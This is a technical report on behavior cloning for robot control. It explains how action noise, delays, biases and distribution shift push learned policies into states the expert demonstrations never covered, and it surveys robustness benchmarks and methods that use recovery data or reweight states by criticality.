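# Action noise and unfamiliar states in policies learned by imitation

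## Learning to act from demonstrations, and what can disturb a learned policy

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person steering a robot by remote control, or another program. The learner produces a policy, a rule that takes in the current situation and returns an action. The simplest form, behavior cloning, treats the examples as pairs of situation and correct action and fits a neural network to them by ordinary supervised learning. Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robot control today relies mainly on behavior cloning and related methods.

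Suppose a robot arm has to place a peg in a hole with about a millimeter of clearance. An operator guides the arm through the insertion a hundred times, a network learns from the recordings, and then the arm works alone. These demonstrations mostly show the task going well. A deployed robot has worn joints, delayed commands and a slightly inaccurate network, and any of these can lead it into states missing from the demonstrations.

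### The parts of a control task

The *state*, written x, is everything that determines what can happen next, including the arm's joint angles and speeds, the position of the hole, and how the peg sits in the gripper. An *observation*, o, is what the sensors deliver. *HYDRA* (Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, 2023) divides observations into the robot's readings of its own body and its readings of the surroundings, such as camera images, and distinguishes both from the true state. The distinction matters for the peg, which can slip in the gripper where no camera sees it. Much of the theory assumes that the policy receives x itself, as do the formulas below except where the sensors are the issue.

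An *action*, u, is the command for one time step, such as a torque, a velocity or a target position. Often the policy only sets a target and a faster low-level controller tracks it, as with the robot arm in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026). In the peg example, an action is a small displacement of the gripper, such as 1 mm left and 2 mm down.

The *dynamics* f give the next state:

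x' = f(x, u)

A *policy* π gives the action for a state x, either as a single value u = π(x) or as a probability π(u | x) for each possible action. The expert's policy is π\* and the learned one is π̂. The *horizon* T is the number of time steps in the task. For example, a ten-second task for an arm that receives 20 commands a second has T = 200. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from a starting state x₁ drawn from some distribution D. The policy gives an action, f produces the next state x₂, and this repeats until the end of the task.

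A *cost* measures how badly a run went. It could be 0 if the peg ends up in the hole and 1 otherwise, or it could be the peg's distance from its proper path, summed over all steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, define execution error as the learned policy's expected cost minus the expert's, when both start from the same distribution. In their setting, the learner has only the recordings and does not know f.

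### What behavior cloning optimizes

Cut the demonstrations into M separate pairs (xᵢ, uᵢ) of state and expert action, and let θ stand for the adjustable weights of the network. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives one training objective for each type of action. When the actions form a finite list (left, right, down, hold), the network outputs a probability for each, and training minimizes the log loss:

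L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln π_θ(uᵢ | xᵢ)

The formula starts from the probability that the network would make all of the expert's recorded choices, which is a product of M probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the minus sign turns maximizing into minimizing. If the expert moved down and the network gave "down" a probability of 0.9, the pair adds 0.11 to the sum, compared with 2.30 if the probability were 0.1.

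When actions are continuous, the network outputs a predicted action μ_θ(x), and training minimizes the squared error:

L(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖uᵢ − μ_θ(xᵢ)‖²

If the expert moves (1.0, −2.0) mm and the policy predicts (1.2, −1.9) mm, the squared error is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 mm². Minimizing squared error is equivalent to minimizing the log loss when the policy is a Gaussian of fixed width centered on μ_θ(x).

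The log loss and the squared error differ when the expert has more than one good option. If the operator passes a clamp on the left in half of the demonstrations and on the right in the rest, a policy trained with the log loss can assign half the probability to each side. The squared error is smallest at the average of the two, which runs into the clamp. Partly for this reason, many current systems use neither formula in its plain form. Some divide continuous commands into bins and apply the log loss to the bins, the case that *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) analyzes. The most popular methods, according to Park and Levine, are diffusion and flow matching, which train a network to turn random numbers into plausible actions. All these methods still fit the expert's actions in the expert's states. The *on-expert error* is the average prediction error on those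 states.

### Why a rollout differs from ordinary prediction

An image classifier that mislabels one photograph gets the next photograph regardless. The peg-placing arm does not have that luxury. If its action at step t is off by ε, the next state is

x' = f(x, u + ε)

and the next camera image shows the peg in a slightly different place. The policy must now act on an input that its own error produced. Belkhale and colleagues add that the change in state can be far out of proportion to ε: in their coffee-making task, a slight change in gripper position can make the robot misgrasp the coffee pod. A peg that arrives a millimeter further over meets the rim of the hole instead of the opening.

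*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that execution changes the distribution of inputs the policy has to handle. The training loss, however, averages only over the expert's inputs. The difference between the two sets of states is called distribution mismatch, or covariate shift.

A learned policy's error can therefore be measured in two ways. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, distinguish the on-expert error from the trajectory error. To measure the trajectory error, they start the expert and the learned policy in the same state, let each run by itself, and add up the squared distances between their states and between their actions, counting at most 1 per time step. Compounding error makes the trajectory error larger than the on-expert error would suggest.

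The effect of a disturbance also depends on how often the policy gets a new observation. In *closed loop*, each action depends on the current state, so x' = f(x, π(x)) at every step. In *open loop*, the robot carries out a planned sequence of actions without new observations. If someone nudges the hole 5 mm to the right, an open-loop arm continues to where the hole used to be. A closed-loop arm receives an image showing the change, but it responds well only if the network outputs a suitable action for that image.

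Many robot policies combine open-loop and closed-loop control. They predict an *action chunk*, a sequence of actions, from one observation, then execute all or part of it before observing again. Park and Levine call this mixture "open-loop", which can confuse readers who know the stricter meaning. Their chunks contain 25 actions, sent at 50 commands a second, so the policy runs for half a second without a new observation.

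### Five places where a deviation can enter

Without disturbance, an expert step follows x' = f(x, π\*(x)). A learned policy's run can differ from the expert's in five ways, each of which changes a different part of this equation.

| Source | Where it enters | The peg |
|---|---|---|
| Policy error | x' = f(x, π\*(x) + e(x)), where e(x) = π̂(x) − π\*(x) | The network commands 1.5 mm left where the expert would move 1 mm |
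| Action noise | x' = f(x, π̂(x) + w) | The network commands 1 mm and the arm executes 1.3 mm |
| Changed dynamics | x' = f̃(x, π̂(x)), with f̃ in place of f | The new peg is heavier and sags in the gripper |
| Changed starting state | x₁ comes from D̃ in place of D | The tray with the hole stands 3 cm from its usual place |
| Observation noise | x' = f(x, π̂(x + v)) | The camera image puts the hole 2 mm from its true position |

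*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a simulation benchmark built around much the same division. In each time step, one "disruptor" alters what the agent observes, the agent picks an action, a second disruptor alters that action, and a third alters the environment in which the action takes effect. The benchmark has no disruptor for policy error, because that error arises inside the agent.

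The five sources behave differently over a run. Policy error depends on the state, so a deterministic network makes the same mistake every time it returns to the same state. A changed starting state acts once, at the beginning. Changed dynamics usually last for the whole run. Observation noise v affects a step only by changing the policy's output by π̂(x + v) − π̂(x), so it has no effect if the output doesn't depend on v.

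Some disturbances fit more than one category in the table. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests vision-language-action models, large policies that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. It classes an outside push on the robot as a change in the environment, since the commands remain intact. For a single step, though, a push that moves the gripper 1 mm left is indistinguishable from action noise of 1 mm. A push on the tray differs from action noise because it moves the hole, which no error in the arm's command could do. A worn joint could count as action noise or as changed dynamics, depending on where one draws the line between command and machine. A robustness figure therefore means little unless one knows where the experimenters inserted the disturbance.

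### Kinds of action noise

Let w be the difference between the executed and the commanded action. Its size matters, and so does its pattern over time.

*Independent random noise* is drawn anew at every step. Guo and colleagues model vibration and irregular motor response with uniform noise, w ~ U(−σ, σ) in each dimension, and Gaussian noise, w ~ N(0, σ²I). They also simulate rare, violent disturbances by giving each component of the action a small chance of jumping by a large amount or flipping to an extreme value.

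*Constant bias* adds the same offset every time. Guo and colleagues attribute it to worn actuators, calibration drift and misaligned joint zero points. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) uses a narrower version, which shifts one dimension of the action by a fixed amount for the length of a chunk. If the arm executes 100 displacement commands without correction along the way, a bias of 0.1 mm adds up to 10 mm, whereas independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm partly cancel and typically total √100 × 0.1 = 1 mm.

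*Delay* means that the action now taking effect belongs to an earlier state:

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π̂(x_{t−d}))

The lag d can arise in the observations the policy receives or in the commands it sends. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) trains a balancing robot with observations that are one control step old and wheel commands that are delayed further in transport. In effect, w is π̂(x_{t−d}) − π̂(x_t), which is nearly zero while the arm moves steadily and large when it should stop or turn.

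The robot's behavior while it waits for the policy also matters. *Homeward* (2026) simulates two cases with a lag of a quarter of a second. In one, the arm holds its pose until the policy finishes computing, while objects around it keep moving. In the other, the arm keeps moving and the policy works from old images, so a new chunk of actions can repeat motion the arm has already made. During the lag, a peg descending at 20 mm a second moves 5 mm.

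*Dropped commands* never arrive, and their effect depends on what the receiver does instead. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) offers two variants: the missing value becomes zero for some number of steps, or the previous action repeats. *CALF* (2026), which concerns control over unreliable networks, lists the second as a standard convention under the name zero-order hold. With displacement commands, a zero stops the arm. A repeat keeps it pressing downward after the peg has touched the rim. (With position commands, a repeat is the harmless option, since the arm stays at its last target.)

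The *worst-case disturbance* is the sequence w₁, …, w_T that raises the cost most while each w_t stays within a size limit δ. Gu and colleagues describe the problem as a zero-sum game between the agent and an adversary. This is useful even without a real adversary, because a policy that withstands the worst disturbance within the limit δ also withstands every other disturbance within it. The worst disturbance is hard to find. Guo and colleagues cannot measure success at each step, so they search for the noise that most increases the policy's training loss and use that noise as a stand-in for the worst disturbance. This search may miss the true worst case, which would make the policy look safer than it is.

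### Noise that moves the robot and noise that corrupts the record

Disturbances occur while the expert is demonstrating, too. In that case, it also matters whether the noise changed the motion, the recorded action, or both.

In the first case, the arm executes π\*(x) + w but the dataset stores π\*(x). The noise moves the peg slightly off course, but each label is still the action the expert intended in the state the peg actually reached. Zhang and colleagues define noisy demonstrations this way. Collecting such data requires a system that separates the command from the executed action, as in *Robotic Data Inoculation* (2026), where software adds a perturbation to the human operator's command.

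In the second case, the dataset stores π\*(x) + w, for instance because the log records the arm's measured motion as the action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a pilot flying a quadcopter in a persistent wind, where the expert's action is the intended heading but the recording contains the actual heading. A third possibility is that noise corrupts the record without affecting the motion. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats this as a special case of its more general model.

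Corrupted labels are not always a disaster. Training on squared error fits the average label for each state. If the noise has mean zero and is unrelated to the state, that average is still π\*(x), and the learner merely needs more data. Noise that persists over time breaks this. In the model of Swamy and colleagues the recorded action is

u_t = π\*(x_t) + w_t + w_{t−1}

and w_{t−1} was also part of the previous action, so it helped to determine x_t. State and label now share a cause that the recording does not contain. Suppose a cable tugs the arm leftward for a second during some demonstrations. The peg is then left of the hole, and the log shows it moving left. A network trained on such data can learn that the thing to do when left of the hole is to go further left, although the operator was steering right the whole time. More demonstrations of the same kind will not remove the error, because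 the average itself is wrong.

### How far it moves, and what the policy does there

Return to the deployed arm. Some disturbance has put it in state x, while an undisturbed expert run would now be in state x\*. One step later the difference between the two runs is

f(x, π̂(x)) − f(x\*, π\*(x\*)) = [f(x, π\*(x)) − f(x\*, π\*(x\*))] + [f(x, π̂(x)) − f(x, π\*(x))]

The first bracket is the displacement that would remain if the expert took over at x. It reflects how far a disturbance moves the system and for how long, and it depends on the machine, the task and the expert's skill at correcting. A system is incrementally stable if such displacements die away at a known rate. The second bracket is the effect of policy error in the disturbed state. It depends on whether the policy has learned what to do in a state the demonstrations may never have included.

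Let x be the peg's sideways distance from the center line, so that x\* = 0 and x' = x + u. Suppose the peg is 2 mm off. The expert would halve the distance, leaving 1 mm. The network, trained only on well-centered approaches, corrects by 0.2 mm, so its next decision starts from 1.8 mm off. The first bracket contributes 1 mm of that error and the second contributes 0.8 mm.

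## Why expert demonstrations miss the states a learned policy reaches

When the peg drifted 2 mm off center, the policy reached a state that the demonstrations barely covered. The effect on performance over a whole deployment depends on how often the policy enters such states and how badly it acts in them.

### Splitting the deployment loss

Let p_E(x) be the share of time steps that the expert's runs spend in state x, and p_L(x) the same share for the learned policy's runs. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, define both by averaging over the T steps of the task. Let ℓ(x) be the policy's loss in state x, for instance the probability that it picks a different action from the expert. With E_E and E_L for averages over the two distributions,

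E_L[ℓ] = E_E[ℓ] + (E_L[ℓ] − E_E[ℓ])

The left side is the deployment loss. The first term on the right is the on-expert error, which training lowers and which can be measured on held-out demonstrations. The expression in brackets is the *shift term*. The demonstrations alone are not enough to compute it, because it depends on which states the learned policy reaches and what the expert would have done in them.

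Suppose the peg policy picks the wrong action in 1% of well-centered states and in 50% of off-center ones. The expert is off center in 0.5% of its steps, and the policy is off center in 10%. The on-expert error is then 0.995 × 0.01 + 0.005 × 0.5 ≈ 0.012, and the deployment loss is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. The shift term is the difference, 0.047, which is about four-fifths of the loss. A validation set drawn from the demonstrations would not measure it.

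The shift term is large only if the distributions differ and the policy does worse where they differ. *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning* (2025), which deals with policies that move to a visually different environment, shows that the gap between two such averages is at most twice the largest loss times the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of states. For the peg it is 0.10 − 0.005 = 0.095, so the upper bound is 2 × 0.5 × 0.095 = 0.095, about double the actual shift term. The gap can be far below this bound if the policy generalizes well.

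Asking the expert about every state the policy reaches is rarely practical on a real robot. Park and Levine could do so because the expert in their simulated tasks is a script. They trained policies on identical information and changed only the scale of the input dimensions. The policies had almost the same training and validation losses, but their success rates differed substantially. On one task, Park and Levine also compared each policy's actions with new expert plans in the states it reached at test time. This error tracked success better than validation error did, though it is imperfect because it also counts different but equally good actions as errors.

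The distance between the learner's and the expert's state distributions can also grow during a run. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measured this for language models that fix software, where the state includes the whole history of the session. Two models trained by behavior cloning and their expert each attempted ten problems 50 times. The learners' histories moved further from the expert's as the sessions went on.

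### Why skill widens the gap

A skilled expert makes few mistakes and corrects them quickly, so its demonstrations contain little recovery data. The expert in the peg example halves its deviation at every step, so a 2 mm error falls below 0.1 mm after five steps and produces only those five steps of recovery data.

Pomerleau noticed this problem early, in *ALVINN* (1989), where he trained a small neural network to steer a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. The training images came from a program that drew 1,200 road scenes, with the road at many positions and angles. The target for each scene was the curve that would bring the van to the center of the road 7 meters ahead, so the data included examples of recovering from off-center positions. The network drove the van along a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. Pomerleau hoped to train on real images while a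 person drove, but warned that the network would then also need examples of returning to the center after a mistake.

Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes how to create the missing views. While a person drove down the middle of the road, software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 m, moving nearby pixels more than distant ones to preserve the perspective. It also adjusted the driver's steering direction to suit each shift. Each image became 15 training examples, covering positions up to 1.75 m to either side. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

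The method works because road geometry determines both the shifted view and the corrected steering. No comparable formula exists for a peg jammed against the rim of a hole, and manipulation data still lack examples of recovery. *RaC* (2025) notes that collecting more full expert demonstrations adds mostly optimal trajectories and leaves failure states thinly covered.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EgoRecovery*, measured the consequence on real robots. They trained policies for four tabletop tasks on 50 successful demonstrations each and ran 20 trials per task from ordinary starts and 20 from failed configurations. The average success rate was 37.5% from ordinary starts and 0% from failed configurations. Adding 300 successful demonstrations by human hands raised the rate from ordinary starts to 45% but left the rate from failed configurations at 0%. When they instead added 50 robot demonstrations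 of recovery, the rate from failed configurations rose to 52.5%. This addition also doubled the robot data, and the test failures resembled those in the recovery data, so the 52.5% rate is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of failure.

Recovery data sometimes matter less. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry in a simulated household-robot competition, reports that the demonstrations contained almost no recoveries and that many runs ended after a single failed grasp. Adding recovery data raised the success rate for turning on a radio from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. But as the main training run progressed, the policy closed most of that gap without recovery data. The entrants concluded that recovery data probably help undertrained models most.

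Using a clumsier expert does not solve the problem either. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) compared two better and two worse operators, each of whom had recorded 50 demonstrations per task. On one task, it took 2.07 demonstrations from the worse pair to match one from the better pair. A clumsy operator does visit more states, but the recordings also present the operator's mistakes as correct actions. Useful demonstrations would show good actions taken from bad states.

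### A perfect fit that fails

A system with one state variable shows how completely the demonstrations can miss the point:

x' = 1.1x + u + w

Without control, a deviation x grows by 10% per step. The expert applies u = −0.6x, which gives x' = 0.5x + w, so the deviation halves at each step apart from the disturbance w. If every demonstration starts at x = 0 with no disturbance, the system stays at 0 and the dataset contains only the pair x = 0 and u = 0, repeated.

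The policy u = −kx fits these data perfectly for any k, including k = 0, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not narrow down k. Any k between 0.1 and 2.1 would keep deviations from growing, but a training method biased toward small weights yields k = 0. This report calls the resulting policy, u = 0, the clone.

Both policies now start at x = 0, with an error added to each action. A constant error of 0.01 moves the expert toward x = 0.01 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.02, where its correction cancels the error. The clone never corrects, so its x grows to 0.01 × (1.1ᵗ − 1) / 0.1 after t steps. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 pushes x in both directions, and the table gives the resulting standard deviation of x.

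| Steps | Constant error: expert | Constant error: clone | Random noise: expert | Random noise: clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.16 | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.98 | 0.012 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 11.6 | 0.012 | 2.6 |

The clone's error on the expert's states is exactly zero, so its entire deployment loss comes from the shift term. At x = 11.6, the expert would choose an action of about −7, while the clone chooses 0. For a linear policy, a single recorded pair away from zero, such as x = 0.01 and u = −0.006, would have fixed k at 0.6. Noise injection is meant to supply such pairs.

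### Mismatch from the learner and mismatch from the environment

In this example, the clone reaches unfamiliar states because it fails to make corrections. A change in the environment, such as a moved tray, can also lead it to unfamiliar states. We can distinguish the two causes by considering which states the expert would reach in the deployment environment. If those states match the demonstrations, the clone reaches unfamiliar states because of its own actions. If the expert would also reach new states, the environment is at least part of the cause.

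Random noise, which was absent from the demonstrations, raises the expert's spread from 0 to 0.012. This increase comes from the environment. The clone's spread is 2.6, and all but 0.012 of that comes from its failure to correct deviations. A slightly unfamiliar environment can thus lead to a far larger mismatch caused by the learner's own errors.

If the tray has moved, new demonstrations with the tray in its new place cover the new states. Demonstrations help much less with the states the learner reaches through its own errors, because the expert will again keep the peg centered.

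*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) distinguishes changed dynamics from another case, in which the dataset's actions are correct but its states are not a fair sample of those the expert visits. This would happen if someone kept only the last centimeter of each insertion.

### Three regimes of difficulty

Behavior cloning often works well, so the mismatch must be more serious in some problems than in others. Spencer and colleagues sort problems by two properties. The first is whether the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, which it may not if, for example, the network is too small or the expert sees something that the sensors miss. The second is the density ratio p_L(x)/p_E(x), which is how many times as often the learner visits a state as the expert does. For the off-center peg, this ratio is 10% / 0.5% =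 20.

If the ratio never exceeds some number C, weighting the expert's states by it gives a bound on the deployment loss:

E_L[ℓ] = E_E[(p_L/p_E) · ℓ] ≤ C · E_E[ℓ]

Let ε be the learned policy's error on states the expert visits, and let k be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on.

| Regime | Policy class contains the expert | Largest density ratio | Extra cost of behavior cloning |
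|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not restricted | Falls to zero as ε does |
| Goldilocks | No | At most C | At most T · C · k · ε |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Up to T² · ε |

In the hard regime, the learner can reach states that the expert never visits, so no amount of recorded data covers them. Spencer and colleagues argue that only further access to the expert helps in this regime. They show that in the Goldilocks regime a simulator can replace this access, because it reveals which states the learner reaches and therefore how to reweight the existing demonstrations.

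They also found that popular benchmarks fall in the easy regime. With 25 expert trajectories, behavior cloning scored 5,349 against the expert's 5,496 on a simulated walking task, and it came within the expert's margin of error on nearly all seven tasks they tried. Good results on such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a method will work on robots whose errors compound.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice. Ge and colleagues' robot experiments are evidence against this for manipulation. If an expert is off course once in 100,000 steps and the learner once in ten, the ratio of these rates is 10,000, which is finite but too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful.

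Action noise also complicates the easy regime. The clone u = 0 has zero error on the expert's states, its policy class contains the expert, and it stays at 0 without disturbances. But the guarantee holds only for the environment in which the expert gave the demonstrations, so it does not cover noise that first appears at deployment.

### Copying the previous action

Sometimes a policy's input includes evidence of its own previous action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the demonstrations well, but when the network drives, the light stays off until something else makes the car brake.

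The previous action is the most common trace of this kind, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the result the copycat problem. Suppose a driver switches between throttle and brake once every 50 steps. A policy that repeats the previous action matches the demonstrations 98% of the time, but it never switches when deployed. If it starts on the throttle, it soon faces a red light with the throttle held on for many steps, which never happens in the demonstrations.

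De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in two control tasks and in three Atari games, where it appeared as a small symbol in the image. The policies reached near-zero validation error with or without it, but those with it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well, or never did. In Pong, the policies with the previous action had lower validation loss but scored worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one without them, but it had 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4.

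Researchers disagree about whether this is a causal problem. De Haan and colleagues argue that the policy misidentifies the cause of the expert's action, and they use experiments to search for the true causes. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner observes all the relevant variables, so strictly speaking there is no hidden cause. They see the problem as ordinary covariate shift, made worse by a feature that predicts the expert's actions well and feeds back into itself. They argue that behavior cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data covering all states. They also report reasonable results after repeating some of the experiments with stronger optimization and different models.

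Later evidence suggests that more demonstrations will not solve the problem if they cover too few states. Park and Levine trained policies on an endless stream of new demonstrations, and adding recent history to the input still reduced success, even though it lowered the prediction error. This does not refute Spencer and colleagues, because their argument requires data that cover all states, and Park and Levine deliberately made their demonstrations narrow. Park and Levine leave open whether the added history hurts because the policies copy the previous action or because a larger input is more likely to contain something unfamiliar.

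### Where a small mistake matters

So far every error has counted equally, but a millimeter matters more at the rim of the hole than halfway across the table. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define the *criticality* of a state as the most harm that a small action error can do there:

C(x) = max_δ Q(x, π\*(x) + δ) − Q(x, π\*(x))

Here Q(x, u) estimates how badly the run will turn out after action u in state x, and each component of δ must stay within a small limit.

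Training an adversary by reinforcement learning against a frozen cloned policy gives an estimate of Q. The adversary adds a bounded disturbance to the policy's action at every step, and its reward falls when the task succeeds. Each state in the demonstrations then gets a score for how much the adversary's disturbance would worsen the expected outcome there. In a hammering task, the score peaks as the gripper lines up with the handle, before it touches anything.

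A theorem explains why such scores are useful. For small errors, the performance lost by the learned policy is at most

E_E[C(x) · ‖π̂(x) − π\*(x)‖²] / ((1 − γ)ε²)

plus smaller terms, where ε is now the limit on the disturbance and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The average runs only over the expert's states. The consequences of drifting away from them enter through C(x), so errors in critical states weigh more. The proof assumes that outcomes vary smoothly with the action, which contact between objects can violate, and that Q is exact. Ciftci and colleagues present it as motivation for their method and claim no guarantee for the trained estimate.

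They used the scores both to give critical states more weight in training and to choose a quarter of the data to train on. The table shows success rates in percent over 100 simulated runs.

| Task | All data, equal weights | All data, weighted by criticality | Random quarter | Quarter chosen by criticality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 68 | 91 | 73 | 83 |
| Turning a faucet | 39 | 47 | 41 | 43 |
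| Inserting a peg | 26 | 25 | 14 | 13 |
| Hammering | 61 | 83 | 60 | 77 |
| Average | 48.5 | 61.5 | 47.0 | 54.0 |

With 100 runs per figure, the 8-point gain on the faucet could be chance, but the gains on stacking and hammering are too large for that. Peg insertion did not improve, apparently because the original policy was already accurate in the critical states. On a real arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, weighting raised success from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook, with 25 runs per figure. Training the adversary took 50 and 150 runs on the robot, many of which presumably had to fail. Reweighting also cannot supply recoveries that the demonstrations lack.

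A further experiment tested whether high scores mark the steps where an adversary does more damage. The adversary could act in only 5% to 30% of steps, depending on the task. Success fell by 13 to 20 percentage points when it acted at the highest-scoring steps, and by 1 to 6 points when it acted at randomly chosen ones.

Random noise of the same size had little effect at the high-scoring steps, so the scores reflect sensitivity to particular harmful directions. But when Ciftci and colleagues added random noise of at most 0.005, on an action scale from −1 to 1, at every step of the cube-stacking task, success fell from 72% to 24%. Much of that drop probably comes from errors that the policy could have recovered from individually.

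## How much performance trained policies lose when their actions are perturbed

Ciftci and colleagues measured a drop in success under random action noise. This may be because the policy acts badly once the noise has moved the arm, or because the noise makes the task harder for any controller, including the expert.

Most measurements of this kind use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. It has four suites of ten tasks each, and one suite contains longer tasks. The policies are vision-language-action models, and the best succeed in more than 95% of ordinary runs. Each action has seven components, which move, turn and close the gripper, and each component ranges from −1 to 1.

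### What a fair measurement needs

A policy's success rate under noise should be compared with its success rate without noise, using the same tasks, starting positions and time limit. One can then report the drop in percentage points or the share of the noise-free success rate that remains. These measures can rank policies differently. A policy that falls from 95% to 57% loses 38 points and keeps 60% of its noise-free success rate, while one that falls from 70% to 35% loses 35 points but keeps 50%.

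The size of the noise has to be interpreted relative to the action range. LIBERO's actions range from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.05 is 2.5% of the range. Converting this to millimeters also requires knowing how far the arm moves in response to a command. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this and tested nine vision-language-action models on altered robot hardware. A full-scale command requests about 5 cm of movement, but the arm covers only about 17% of that before the next command arrives a twentieth of a second later. An error of 0.05 in one component therefore moves the gripper by roughly 0.4 mm per step. At 5 commands a second instead of 20, the arm covers 64% of each requested distance and overshoots. Success across eight of the models then fell from 93.2% to 15.3%, even though the commands contained no noise.

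The loss also depends on the control mode. Most LIBERO policies command displacements, so an error in one step remains until a later action corrects it. A policy that commands absolute positions sends a full target at every step, so less of an earlier error remains. Cui and colleagues rotated all commands by 2 to 25 degrees to simulate drift in the calibration between camera and arm. Averaged over five severity levels, the success rate fell from 97.6% to 96.8% for X-VLA, which outputs absolute poses, and from 96.6% to 67.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs displacements. The two models also differ in training data and in how many actions they predict at once, so the control mode may not explain the whole difference.

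Finally, one needs the expert's own loss under the same noise. Let S_E(σ) and S_L(σ) be the success rates of the expert and the learned policy at noise level σ. The policy's excess loss is

[S_L(0) − S_L(σ)] − [S_E(0) − S_E(σ)]

Suppose noise lowers the peg policy's success from 95% to 50% and the expert's from 98% to 70%. The policy loses 45 points and the expert loses 28, so the remaining 17 points of the policy's loss are attributable to imitation.

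Few benchmarks can run their expert, because the expert was usually a person. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with commands adjusted to cancel the fault. With the commands rotated by up to 25 degrees, the replay succeeded at 93% to 107% of its usual rate, so the task remained feasible. The eight policies averaged 27.9% at the largest rotation. Replay can test feasibility under a fixed fault but not under random noise, because a replay given every error in advance could cancel all of them. Testing random noise requires an expert that observes the result of each error and reacts.

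A reference controller can also be too weak, so its failure doesn't mean that a task is impossible. When the robot's base was in a different place, Cui and colleagues' scripted controller failed to show that 14 of 40 cases were solvable, but trained policies solved 13 of those 14.

A large number of runs can make a result look more precise than it is, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In the same benchmark, treating 168,000 runs as independent gave a 95% interval of 76.5% to 76.9% for average success at medium severity. Treating tasks, rather than runs, as independent widened the interval to 74.2% to 78.9%.

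### RobustVLA and the claim that actions are most fragile

Guo and colleagues tested several models under 17 perturbations in four modalities: action, observation, environment and instruction. They also trained RobustVLA, a more robust version of the model π0. The table shows the average success rate, in percent, for each modality.

| Modality | Perturbations | π0 | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Uniform noise, Gaussian noise, constant bias, random flips, spikes | 44.5 | 53.3 |
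| Observation | Gaussian noise, dead pixels, blur, color change, rotation, shift | 62.6 | 90.0 |
| Environment | Outside force, irrelevant objects, lighting | 74.8 | 76.9 |
| Instruction | Changed words, changed sentence structure, confusing additions | 80.9 | 88.5 |
| All 17 | | 62.6 | 76.6 |

Without perturbation, π0 succeeded in 96.0% of runs and RobustVLA in 95.5%. In a separate test with increasing noise, π0's success rate fell to 52.4% at an action noise level of 0.05, and the policy failed completely at 0.1. Image noise seriously reduced success only at much higher percentages of its range. Guo and colleagues conclude that action is the most fragile modality.

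The averages support that conclusion for π0, but the effects of individual perturbations varied widely. Dead pixels did more damage than any action perturbation, leaving 20.8%. The outside force, whose effect resembles action noise, left 37.1%. Percentages of range are also a questionable way to compare perturbations, because a 5% error in a command need not be equivalent to a 5% error in pixel brightness.

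Within the action modality, the pattern over time matters at least as much as the size:

| Action perturbation | Size | π0 (%) | RobustVLA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Up to ±0.04 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation 0.3 | 31.4 | 36.0 |
| Constant bias | 0.03 | 23.0 | 42.3 |
| Random flips to an extreme value | 5% chance per component | 52.7 | 58.7 |
| Spikes | 5% chance per component, size 1 | 51.7 | 59.7 |

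A constant bias of 0.03 hurt π0 more than Gaussian noise ten times as large. This makes sense for displacement commands, because a bias accumulates while random errors partly cancel. Over 100 uncorrected steps, either one typically adds up to an error of 3 in action units.

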